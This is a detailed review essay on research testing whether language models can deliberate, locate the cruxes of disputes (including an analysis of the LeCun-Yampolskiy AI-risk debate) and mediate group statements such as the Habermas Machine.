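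He used GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2, each from a different developer. Some ran both with and without extended reasoning, and two of the groups mixed models from different developers, which made 11 configurations. Each configuration ran 15 times on each topic. In five runs, the models were told only to deliberate. In another five, they were also told to give reasons, consider the common good, engage with other people's arguments and avoid premature consensus. In the remaining five, which served as a control, they filled in the survey twice without any discussion. This made 1,980 runs, 1,320 of them with a discussion.

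| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of discussion, on a scale of 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Change in DRI | +0.099 | +0.029 |
| Diversity of views before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Diversity of views after discussion | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The figures for the index and for diversity come from the runs with the fuller instructions. Software scored the quality of discussion by looking for features such as justification and respect. The human score comes from a separate Europe-wide deliberative poll. Diversity is the average distance between two members' survey answers.

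By these measures, the models' discussions were about as good as people's, but they improved consistency much less. Flechtner calls the result "procedurally excellent but epistemically shallow", and the transcripts fit that description. The models acknowledged each other's points and built elaborate policies together, but they rarely defended incompatible positions. Flechtner's warning that judging the discussions by how they were conducted would miss this is well supported.

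The comparison of the gains is less certain. The models' gain is about 30% of the human one, but its margin of error runs from −0.004 to 0.076, so the true effect could be zero or most of what people achieved. The gain also varied widely by topic. The models gained about 0.24 on the Fremantle bridge, more than the 0.13 that Niemeyer and colleagues recorded for the citizens, but the models' scores fell on Swiss healthcare and on begging in Uppsala. Flechtner thinks the models do better on practical local questions than on ethically contested ones, though he regards the results for single topics as only suggestive.

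The two groups also deliberated under very different conditions. Citizens spent days hearing from experts and arguing with each other, including at lunch, while the models exchanged two rounds of text and received no new information. Each model's prompt for the second survey included its earlier answers and a request to update them, which may have made it less likely to change them. A fairer test would give the models the briefing papers and more time, or limit citizens to two rounds of text.

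The lack of diversity is also partly due to the study's design, since most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions. But even groups that mixed models from different developers reached only about 9.5, half the human figure, which fits Flechtner's suggestion that similar training gives models a shared starting point.

He also emphasises that people's views moved closer together during discussion while the models' views moved further apart. Both changes were small, about 6% for people and 4% for models. The spread of a group's views may not be the most useful thing to measure. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, argue that it doesn't show whether discussion changes who agrees with whom, since a group can end up as divided as it started but along different lines.

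### Giving the models different views

Flechtner anticipated the objection about identical instructions and ran a small pilot to address it. For three topics, he sorted the human participants' survey answers into five clusters and had a model write a profile of each cluster's point of view. He then gave each of the five model instances in a group a different profile. He ran 60 of these discussions, using two models.

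This produced plenty of disagreement at the start, with diversity rising to 27.7, well above the human 18.8. That is probably partly because every cluster got one seat in five, however few people it contained. On energy policy, one of the 29 participants formed a cluster alone, so that person's views carried as much weight as those of the largest cluster, which had 14 members.

With the added diversity, the models' consistency fell slightly, by an amount that could easily be chance. Their agreement on the reasons rose by 0.066, nearly as much as among people (0.077). Their agreement on the options did not change, while among people it rose by 0.104. Flechtner infers that models adjust their reasons to fit their preferences, while people do the reverse.

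The results don't fully support that inference. If the models had been fitting their reasons to their preferences, the two should have matched better afterwards, raising the index, but the index did not rise. A simpler explanation may be that the models kept their rankings of the options because Flechtner told each one to adopt its viewpoint consistently, in the surveys as well as the discussion. The pilot does show that assigning different opinions to models is not enough to make them deliberate like a citizens' assembly.

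### Fifty-four models and 526 people

In 2025 Kreia Umbelino and Veri tested models one at a time, giving the surveys from 24 deliberations to 54 off-the-shelf models and comparing the answers with those of 526 people who had taken part. *The Deliberative Deficit* reports that the people scored 0.34 on average and the models 0.18, and that people scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases. Of the 54 models, 23 did consistently worse than people and the other 31 did about as well. Larger, newer or reasoning models were not reliably better.

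The people answered after deliberating, while the models answered without a discussion or a transcript to read. The result is therefore a baseline for models rather than an upper limit. The 31 models still matched people who had spent days on the question, which is rather impressive.

Developers have released newer models since both studies, and the results may not apply to them. The 54 models showed no clear trend, but this is only a weak reason not to assume that newer models would do better, because models have changed a lot since. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the group experiments with current models, although *Can LLMs deliberate?* makes its simulation software, DelibSim, openly available. Veri, in *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes*, describes a more direct test than the pilot: a project that models the views of real assembly members and checks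 whether the models reproduce the members' patterns of reasoning.

### Describing other people's disagreement

A model does not need to deliberate about the Bloomfield dispute to describe it, and the statements people have given it contain the diversity it needs. Flechtner's results therefore do not prove that models describe disputes badly.

They do suggest that a model that starts with one standard picture of an issue may describe a disagreement wrongly, by using that picture to fill gaps in what people have said. If a resident says only that she wants the road closed, it would be safer to ask her why than to let the model guess. The 2025 comparison gives some reason to distrust the guess, since many models' own answers connected reasons to choices less consistently than people's did.

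Flechtner's pilot includes an accidental test of this. To make the profiles, a model received five positions that distinguished a cluster of participants and described that point of view in six to eight sentences. A different model then read the description and tried to pick out the five positions from the full list of statements. Flechtner accepted a profile if the second model got at least three right, including whether the cluster was for or against each one. All 15 profiles eventually passed, after an average of about six attempts each. Three out of five is a low bar for a text that is supposed to represent somebody, and no one who held the views checked the result.

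One profile describes 11 participants in the discussion of Swiss healthcare. Their five positions concerned the influence of private insurers, contributions based on income, drug prices, tax deductions for medical expenses and help with premiums. The profile is fluent and sympathetic, and it says that people with this view would accept longer waits for non-urgent treatment, although none of the five positions mentions waiting times. Flechtner's instructions asked for trade-offs that these people would accept, so the model supplied some. A reader could not tell which sentences came from the participants and which from the model.

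## Whether language models can find where the parties really differ

In Flechtner's pilot, a model given only five survey positions generated opinions to fill the gaps. Models may do better when people have explained their views at length. Koçak and colleagues tried this with several hundred podcast interviews, and their method describes in unusual detail how a model might find exactly where two people disagree.

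### Taking an argument apart

The method treats an opinion as a conclusion that rests on a chain of premises. Each premise is one of five types, illustrated here with invented statements about the Bloomfield Track.

| Type of premise | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What a word covers | A road only counts as access if an ordinary car can use it. |
| Current fact | What is or was the case | The Track floods every wet season. |
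| Forecast | What will happen | More people will settle along the Track. |
| Cause | What leads to what | Mud from the Track harms the reef. |
| Evaluation | What is good or bad | Residents' needs should come first. |

Three operators link the premises. *Combination* (+) joins premises that work together, *implication* (⇒) connects premises to their conclusion, and *valuation* (^) adds a value judgement to a claim. For example, an Optimist might argue: tourists will use the road + people who have seen a rainforest care more about it ⇒ the road will help the forest ^ helping the forest is good.

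Koçak and colleagues had models carry out the analysis in six steps:

1. Summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI.
2. Extract the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one, including premises the guest never stated.
3. Sort the conclusions by topic and by attitude, and pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker.
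4. Ask whether one person could hold both conclusions. If so, the pair does not count as a disagreement.
5. In the remaining pairs, find the *differences*, meaning points on which the two chains make incompatible claims about the same thing, and give each difference one of the five types.
6. Separate *root* differences from *derivative* ones. A difference is derivative if it would disappear once the speakers settled some other difference.

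At each step, a DeepSeek model and Anthropic's Claude worked independently, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision.

People leave a lot unsaid, so the second step relies on the assumption that a speaker means the argument to be coherent. The models supply whatever premise would make it so. For example, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy compared controlling a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) to keeping a hugely complex program free of bugs for a hundred years or more. The models added a premise he hadn't stated, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. His argument makes little sense without it. About three quarters of the conclusions in the study rest on at least one premise that the models supplied.

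### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Koçak and colleagues illustrate the method by comparing separate interviews with Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found 15 premises behind LeCun's conclusion, 8 behind Yampolskiy's, and 7 differences between them.

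| LeCun | Yampolskiy | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Superintelligence will emerge gradually. | AI systems will keep improving, modify themselves and meet malicious actors. | Forecast | Root |
| B. People can use good AI systems against rogue ones. | Existential risks allow no second chance. | Cause | Root |
| C. Countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. | Existential risks allow no second chance. | Fact | Root |
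| D. Developers can add safeguards step by step. | Permanent safety would take software with no bugs for a century or more. | Cause | Derives from A |
| E. Developers can build in rules such as "obey humans". | No method of verification gives complete certainty. | Fact | Derives from A |
| F. Better AI is also more controllable AI. | A system that modifies itself can escape any guarantee. | Cause | Derives from A |
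| G. AI safety is like making jet engines safer over decades. | AI safety is like building a perpetual motion machine. | Cause | Derives from A |

They infer that the dispute is about three questions that researchers could study, and not about values, since both men regard human extinction as unacceptable.

The table summarizes two long conversations well, and a listener would have to work hard to produce it. Its sorting of the differences into roots and derivatives is less convincing. Differences B and C both depend on Yampolskiy's claim that there is no second chance, so settling that claim might settle both and leave two roots instead of three. The table lists difference E as a derivative of A, but Yampolskiy could accept that superintelligence will arrive slowly and still hold that no verification is ever certain.

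A root difference need not be a crux either. LeCun has three separate arguments for his conclusion, and only one of them uses the claim about countermeasures in C, so he could give up that claim and keep his conclusion. The sixth step tests whether settling one difference would remove another, not whether it would change anyone's mind.

The inference about values is weaker still. Neither man's chain contains an evaluation, stated or supplied, so the models had no values to compare. LeCun and Yampolskiy surely agree that extinction is unacceptable, but they may disagree about how small the risk of it has to be. LeCun says that the risk is manageable, while Yampolskiy asks for a guarantee. Two people who think a disaster equally likely can still disagree about whether to go ahead, and no research on AI would settle that. The two conclusions may not even conflict, in which case the pair would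 not count as a disagreement by the method's own test. Someone could believe both that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee and that the risk is manageable, as most people do about flying.

### What divides three debates

The interviews come from nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Its guests include many leading AI researchers and technology executives. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, and Koçak and colleagues compared opposing sides on three topics: whether AI threatens human survival, how it will affect jobs, and how it will affect human relationships.

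| | Survival | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pairs compared | 9,182 | 2,358 | 1,030 |
| Pairs that truly conflict | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Roots about causes | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Roots about forecasts | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Roots about current facts | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Roots about evaluations | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 33.4% (25.6%) |

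The figures in brackets are each type's share of all the premises in the paired arguments. If people were equally likely to differ over any premise, each type would make up roughly that share of the differences. The 33.4% for relationships covers all differences, not only roots.

The second row, on relationships, may be the most useful. Three quarters of the pairs that looked opposed did not contradict each other. For example, optimists argue that AI companions relieve loneliness, and pessimists argue that automated shops remove everyday human contact. A person can easily believe both, so describing the debate as two camps with opposite views would greatly overstate how much they disagree.

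When people did conflict, it was seldom over current facts, even though facts were the most common type of premise. On survival, two thirds of the roots were causes or forecasts. On jobs, nearly half were forecasts, mainly about whether new work will replace the old, as it has in the past. On relationships, evaluations were more prominent, because people disagreed about what counts as a good human connection. But the excess of evaluations could easily be due to chance, since that debate has only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions.

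The low figure for facts may partly reflect the guests, since people who build or study AI for a living probably have more information in common than the public does. The number of pairs also overstates the amount of evidence. The 9,182 comparisons on survival come from 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so a single argument can appear in about a hundred pairs. Koçak and colleagues account for this repetition in their margins of error, and the findings on causes, forecasts and facts in the survival and jobs debates still hold.

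### Who checked the result

Two doctoral students checked the models' extraction of arguments. They first extracted conclusions and chains by hand from 30 summaries, then read the models' extractions from the same summaries. They accepted 196 of 200 chains without reservation and found nothing invented. In an earlier round, with an older version of the system, at least one of them had reservations about 11 of 109 chains.

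This is strong evidence that the models can turn a summary into a list of premises. But models also wrote the summaries, and the students did not check these against the interviews, so they could not have caught a misleading summary. Koçak and colleagues report no similar human check of the later steps, where the models decide what two people differ over, what type of difference it is and which differences are roots. For these steps, they report only how often the models agreed with one another. On survival, both worker models found the difference that GPT-4.1 settled on in 74.2% of cases, and they agreed on its type in 84.6% of the cases where they had matched. Both agreed with the final sorting of roots in 72.5% of cases.

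These rates are respectable, but models with similar training can agree on the same mistake. Models are also likely to be least reliable on arguments that are hard to classify. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models agreed with human coders at about 0.89 on clear texts, where 1 is perfect agreement, but at only 0.66 on texts that divided the humans. Much of that drop probably comes from the texts rather than the models. Still, the hard cases matter most here because the parties would often classify those arguments differently.

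Koçak and colleagues designed the method to work without the disputants, and no speaker checked the results. They acknowledge that the method describes what people said, not necessarily how those people reached their views. This is reasonable for a description aimed at bystanders, but it is a problem for values, because the speakers left 42.5% of the evaluations unstated and the models supplied them.

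Koçak and colleagues expect the objection that, because people hide or omit their values, an analysis of text will miss conflicts over them. Their first defence is that the models infer unstated values, so silence does not automatically count as agreement. This is better than ignoring unstated values, but the inferred ones are guesses. A model filling a gap in an argument will tend to supply an ordinary value that nearly everyone holds, and if it does this for both opponents, they will appear to share that value. Their second defence is that a months-long project between opposing experts, who had ample opportunity to discuss values, also traced the dispute mainly to causes and forecasts. This is good support for the finding on survival, but the project did not cover jobs or relationships.

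The comparison of Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the companion chatbot Replika, with the neuroscientist and podcaster Andrew Huberman shows why it would help to ask the parties themselves where they differ. Kuyda argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Huberman does not dispute her measurements but finds real human interaction preferable. The models labelled all their differences as evaluations. One root disagreement pairs her claim that AI can make users feel deeply seen with his claim that people value and prefer human interaction. But her claim is about what AI can do, and he could accept it without changing his mind. She might reply that they differ about what lonely people can realistically get, which is a question of fact. Asking them both might have cleared this up.

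Researchers can ask the parties themselves when they have access to them. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) collected 116 hidden disagreements from real meetings, each confirmed by participants. Some were about what a word meant or what a task included. Others were *criterial*: people shared a goal but used different standards to judge whether they had achieved it. LeCun and Yampolskiy may disagree about safety in this way, and this kind of disagreement doesn't obviously fit any of the five types.

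### Asking a model for the cruxes

Most people who want to understand a dispute will ask a chatbot what the parties really disagree about, rather than collect transcripts. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested a version of this request by asking models to predict which issues their own forecasts would differ on.

The main test used 59 games from an American college basketball tournament. A model wrote nine forecasts of each game, all from the same set of scouting reports. A further step compared all 36 pairs of forecasts for each game and extracted the factual questions on which each pair took opposite sides. Separately, the model read all the reports, without seeing any forecast, and predicted which questions forecasts would differ on. For Iowa State's possible game against Kentucky, for instance, one predicted question was whether free throws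 would be decisive. One question the forecasts actually differed on was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

Reber and colleagues took up to 25 questions from each list, grouped those with the same meaning, and counted the groups that contained questions from both lists. On average, 13.4% of the groups did. When they randomly shuffled the "predicted" and "found" labels, the overlap rose to 39.2%. The real overlap was below this baseline in 55 of the 59 games.

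The baseline is how much the lists would overlap if both came from the same pool of questions, so scoring below it doesn't mean that a model did worse than guessing. It means that the model predicted differences on one sort of question, but its forecasts differed on another.

The second test used 15 events from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, with about 30 forecasts of each. The overlap was 39.9%, against a baseline of 70.9%. This gap is less surprising, because each forecast used its own web searches, while the model making the predictions was given only the question. The basketball test is cleaner, because the model was given everything the forecasts relied on.

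Vague predictions explain only part of the result. When Reber and colleagues asked for more specific questions on basketball, the gap shrank by about a third, but only because the baseline fell; the overlap stayed at about 17%. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also fell short. Reading one finished forecast worked better than predicting, with an overlap of 18.8% against a baseline of 25.1%, but still missed many of the questions.

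These cruxes come from a model rather than from human opponents. Nine forecasts by one small model may differ because each happened to use different statistics, whereas a Pragmatist and a Preservationist have argued from settled positions for years. The scoring also counts every question equally, so missing a trivial one lowers the score as much as missing one that would change the forecast. For human disputes, the main practical lesson is to have the model compare what each side has actually said, because its expectations about a dispute may be wrong.

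A model might still name questions that are worth asking, even if they are not the ones its forecasts differ over. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, tested this with 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. They gave eight models up to ten news articles on each question and asked for one crux, a yes-or-no question that events should answer within a 30-day window. Another model found out when that happened, and Dai and colleagues compared the average market price in the 24 hours before with the 24 hours after. If the market's probability moved from p to p′, the crux scored:

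p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

The score was in bits, and a crux scored zero if the market did not move or if events could not clearly resolve it.

| | Average score (bits) | Equivalent move from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model | 0.016 | to about 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | to about 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | to about 57% |
| The other five models | 0.009 to 0.012 | to about 56% |
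| A moment chosen at random | 0.007 | to about 55% |
| The best moment, chosen with hindsight | 0.129 | to about 71% |

Only the top three models did significantly better than a random moment. No one could reach the hindsight score, because surprises often move markets. All eight models are older than today's best, and scores closely tracked general ability, so current models may well do better.

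A crux's score on the benchmark can also depend heavily on its wording. One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the crux from DeepSeek's model was whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved in response to the arrests, so Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, after traders had mostly adjusted, and DeepSeek's nearly identical crux scored 0.002 bits. People who agree that "the evidence on reef damage" is their crux could have the same problem if they haven't agreed which survey would count.

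CruxBench uses a market rather than opposing sides. It also cannot reward a crux about values, such as whether residents should come before the forest, because no event will settle that question by next month. Even a very high score would show only that a model can find cruxes that events can settle soon.

### Methods that lean towards an answer

Some tools are more likely to find one kind of disagreement because of how they work. One example is *TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026). A user enters an argument, say for a universal basic income, and the system sets out how up to three of six worldviews would respond. The six include libertarian, religious-conservative and communist profiles, each with its own values, principles and definitions of words such as "freedom". A language model then classifies the disagreements as conflicts of values, definitions, assumptions or priorities.

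TruthSplit holds the argument's factual premises constant and changes only the worldview. This is a sensible way to teach students that values matter, but it steers the result toward differences in values. Applied to the Track, it would probably trace the dispute between Preservationists and Optimists to their principles, when they actually disagree about whether the road harms the forest.

Stieger and colleagues tested whether people could use and understand the system. The participants were three philosophy students and 52 other people, all of whom called themselves centrists, so no libertarian or communist assessed the system's output. The larger group rated the analysis of disagreements 4.07 out of 5 for clarity. The researchers did not test whether that analysis was correct, leaving that to future work. The scores for each worldview on 16 political dimensions correlated only modestly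 with the students' own ratings (0.33), and the students often disagreed widely with one another.

In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) propose a scheme that also tends to attribute disagreement to values. Five copies of a model each decide whether a website should keep or remove a post, after being told to emphasise different concerns, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Software measures how similar their written reasons are. If the reasons are similar but the decisions differ, Wawer and Chudziak take this as a likely sign of a conflict of values and send the post to a human. If both differ, they treat the post as ambiguous and look for more context.

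*Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) later tested the scheme on 1,000 posts that people had already rated for hatefulness. The table shows the raters' average disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1, with the number of posts in brackets.

| | Similar reasons | Different reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **Models mostly agree on the decision** | 0.59 (41) | 0.34 (197) |
| **Models disagree on the decision** | 0.81 (127) | 0.73 (635) |

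People disagreed most about posts in the cell where the scheme predicts disagreement, so the scheme can help a website decide which posts need human review. It does not show why people disagreed, as Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge in the later paper. One post in that cell complained that "these people" were destroying everything "we" had built. The models' decisions may have differed because they gave different weight to free expression and harm, or because it was unclear who "these people" were.

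The Deliberative Reason Index makes almost the same comparison, between agreement on reasons and agreement on what to do. When two people have similar reasons but opposite preferences, researchers who use the index see them as inconsistent and hope that discussion will help, while Wawer and Chudziak see a conflict that more discussion may not resolve. Either interpretation can be wrong. If a Preservationist and an Optimist differ only over whether the road harms the forest, they fit the pattern that supposedly indicates a conflict of values, but they disagree about a fact.

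Cavatorta and Rago (2026), in *Argumentation for Common Ground*, used opinion polls to look for peace agreements that both Israelis and Palestinians might accept. They considered eight possible clauses, such as a freeze on settlements and shared access to holy sites. Claude Opus 4.7 searched reports of national polls for reasons people gave for or against each clause. Cavatorta and Rago kept 29 of these, 14 from Israelis and 15 from Palestinians, after checking each by hand against its source. They then built a diagram in which reasons support or attack clauses, and clauses support or attack whole agreements. They set each reason's starting strength by the percentage of poll respondents who held it. Access to holy sites, the one change that both sides endorsed, appeared in the largest number of acceptable agreements.

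The manual check shows that the quotations were real, but not that they support the points they are used for in the diagram. For example, one poll found that 69% of Palestinians were satisfied with a prisoner release. In the diagram, this is an argument for a clause on mutual amnesty, which a Palestinian could welcome far less than the release of Palestinian prisoners.

A separate test compared the method's ranking of 64 agreements with rankings from a survey of 1,152 Israelis and 1,152 Palestinians. The correlation was moderate, at 0.448. But the test used survey estimates as inputs, not the reasons Claude had found, so it is not evidence about Claude's contribution. Respondents were also not asked for their reasons, and Cavatorta and Rago name asking for them as a next step.

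### Errors the parties can catch, and errors they may share

A party can usually spot an error about its own view. One of the doctoral students had noted that the AI researcher Andrew Ng expected AI to increase inequality and concentrate power. The models had recorded this only as support for another conclusion, that debates about controlling advanced AI are a distraction. The student thought this was reasonable. Ng might agree, or he might say that inequality was his main point. The people behind the Swiss healthcare profile could have quickly said whether they would accept longer waits. These mistakes are easy to fix if someone sends each side the part about itself.

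Some omissions are obvious to only one side. None of the eight clauses in the Israeli and Palestinian study concerns the return of Palestinian refugees, one of the oldest issues in the conflict. Many Palestinians would notice the omission immediately, while an Israeli reader might be content to leave the issue out.

Both sides may also overlook the same issue, as they could have overlooked the question of who should own the land at Bloomfield. A model that works only from their statements will leave it out too. A model's broad reading could help here, since it can suggest options that neither side mentioned, and these are easy to reject. But a model with a narrow picture of the issue may overlook the same option, so it would be safer to also ask people outside both camps, in this case the Kuku Yalanji.

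A value dispute mislabelled as factual is harder to catch, because both sides may like the label. Suppose a description reads, "The parties differ over whether the Track damages the reef." Both sides will sign it, because the Preservationist expects the evidence to show damage and the Pragmatist expects it not to. The state then pays for another survey. Whatever the survey finds, the Pragmatist still wants the road for the residents and the Preservationist still wants the forest left alone. The opposite mistake, treating a factual dispute as one over values, is just as harmful, because people may stop looking for evidence that would settle it.

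Many of these errors can be caught by asking the parties, "If this turned out the other way, would you change your mind about the road?" If the Pragmatist would keep the Track open even over a dying reef, reef damage is not a crux for him, and the description should include what is. A model can write such a question for every line in seconds, and it could guess the answers. Its guesses would not replace asking the parties, although people also misjudge what would change their minds, and someone who wants to look open to evidence has a reason to say yes.

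## Whether every side accepts the description as fair

For the parties to catch a model's errors, someone has to show them the draft and decide what counts as their approval. Suppose the council sends a description of the Bloomfield dispute to a group of people from each camp. Each person says whether it is accurate and fair to their own side, and whether it is accurate and fair to the others. A group accepts the description if most of its members answer yes to both questions, and the description passes only if every group accepts it.

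The people asked whether a description is fair have to hold the views it describes, since outsiders may not notice what is missing. The council has to report each group's answer separately, because a good average can hide one group's rejection. It also has to ask people whether the description is fair, not what they think of the road. A Preservationist may call an account fair while disagreeing with most of the opinions in it.

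Researchers who study AI-written texts have asked related questions, such as whether people agree with a statement, whether a summary represents their opinion, or which of two answers leans further left. In some studies, software judged the texts. A high score on any of these measures is encouraging, but it doesn't show that every side accepts the description as fair.

### Three drafts and three groups

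The council also needs a way to choose between drafts. Suppose it has three:

- **Draft A** lists the options in order of access and describes at length what residents would lose if the road closed.
- **Draft B** arranges the options both ways, by access and by road or no road. It includes the forecast that small upgrades will bring settlement, and states who disputes it.
- **Draft C** states only that everyone wants what is best for the region and that people differ over how to manage the Track.

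The three groups rate each draft for fairness from 1 to 7. The ratings are invented.

| Draft | Pragmatists | Optimists | Preservationists | Average | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 6 | 2 | **5.0** | 2 | 84 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4.7 | 3 | **90** |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | **4** | 64 |

If the council chooses the draft with the highest average rating, it publishes A, which the Preservationists think is unfair. If it chooses the draft whose lowest rating is highest, it publishes C, which gives readers almost no information. B is probably the most useful draft, but the council publishes it only if it multiplies each draft's ratings together and chooses the highest product.

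Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, treat these rules as members of one family. If *u* stands for each of *n* ratings, a draft's score is:

W = [(1/n) × Σ u^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much extra weight low ratings get. At α = 0, the score is the average of the ratings. At α = 1, where a separate formula applies, it is the *n*th root of the ratings' product, which ranks drafts in the same order as the product. As α grows without limit, only the lowest rating counts.

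Asking the groups to rank the drafts would not help the Preservationists. Pragmatists and Optimists both prefer A to B and B to C, so A wins every head-to-head vote by two groups to one.

The lowest-rating rule protects each group, but it rewards vague wording, because a text that says little gives people little to dislike. It also rewards exaggeration. The Pragmatists prefer B to C, and can get B by giving C a 2 instead of their honest 4. The Preservationists can respond by giving B a 1. If every group gives a 1 to everything except its favourite, all three drafts have the same lowest rating and the rule can't be used to choose between them. A group that would prefer no agreed description can reject every draft, or demand a concession on the road itself in return for its signature.

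People can also distort averages by exaggerating. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a later essay from the same research programme, warns that people may gain an advantage by overstating how much they like or dislike an option. Rankings limit this because nobody can put a draft lower than last, but people can still rank dishonestly.

The council might do better to use the ratings to find what needs fixing. It could ask the Preservationists which sentences kept B's rating at 3, fix what it can, and publish their remaining objections with the text. This also makes refusal less useful as a tactic, because a group that gives no reasons will have no objections published.

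The choice of rule may matter less when the drafts are similar. Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest rating when they selected statements by different rules, possibly because all the candidates came from the same model. When they silently left out some group members' opinions while generating statements, those members were more likely to dissent, which suggests that people can often tell when a text has ignored them.

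### The Habermas Machine

Bakker and several of the same colleagues at Google DeepMind later built the best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, most of them volunteers from an online platform.

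The participants, usually in groups of five, never spoke to one another. They took about 15 minutes over each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
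5. The participants rate and rank these statements, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting method in both the simulated and the real elections selects any statement that would beat each of the others head to head. In the Bloomfield example, it would select Draft A.

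People preferred the revised statement 64% to 68% of the time. To check that they were not favouring it just because it came later, Tessler and colleagues had another 50 groups compare revisions that used their criticisms with statements that ignored them. The groups still ranked the revisions higher.

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one person in each to write statements for the other five. These mediators had some training but were not professionals, and they could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. The comparison covered only first drafts, because the human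 mediators could not revise their statements after criticism.

Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the same statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. Their ratings of the two kinds of author did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly. That last question is the closest to fairness, yet the article's one-page summary reports higher "perceived fairness" for the machine.

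To measure how much weight the machine gave minority opinions, Tessler and colleagues used software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. They drew a line between a plain "yes" and a plain "no" to each question and placed every opinion and group statement along it. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of the group on average. The machine's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, matching their share. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36.

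This is good evidence that the machine did not just write what the majority wanted to hear. But it only shows where a statement falls between yes and no, and a statement could fall in the right place and still omit the minority's reasons. The evidence also comes from the wording of the statements, not from minority members' judgments of them.

Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to match the UK population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. They discussed nine subjects, including immigration and Brexit, and endorsed the statements about as strongly as the volunteers had. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five subjects but not at all on Brexit. Across the main experiments, positions within groups moved somewhat closer together, but this did not happen when other groups read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator.

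### What participants were agreeing to

Participants mainly rated whether they personally agreed with a statement. That is a sensible way to measure common ground, but a description of a dispute includes views that each reader rejects.

An example from Bakker and colleagues' earlier system, which they chose at random from the questions that had divided people, shows the difference. Three participants considered whether to lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits in general, to reduce pollution and deaths. Another wanted some of the slower limits, such as 30 miles an hour in built-up areas, lowered further. The third thought the limits were mainly fine. The model wrote, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate", and recommended stricter enforcement and more education about pollution. The statement left out that two of the three wanted at least some limits lowered.

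The Habermas Machine is a later and better system, and its statements can report a range of views. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a statement because they think the process behind it was fair, even if they don't agree with all of it. In the main experiments, participants reported in two thirds of the rounds that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. This is impressive for a mediator, but it doesn't show whether participants would have accepted an account of where they still differed.

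Critics have focused on the machine's emphasis on agreement. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that its design overvalues agreement, keeps participation private and reduces people to writing and rating opinions. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Both are fair criticisms of the machine as a model of democracy, but they matter less if a council only wants a draft.

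The developers warn in their later essay that with larger groups, a system that optimises for endorsement might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". The groups of five got informative statements, but a thousand people would raise many more objections, and a bland statement like Draft C is an easy way to avoid them.

The experiments may also have been easier than a real dispute. Tessler and colleagues removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments, no law or budget depended on the result, and participants gained nothing by refusing to endorse a statement. The later essay leaves open whether people would still take part in good faith with real political stakes.

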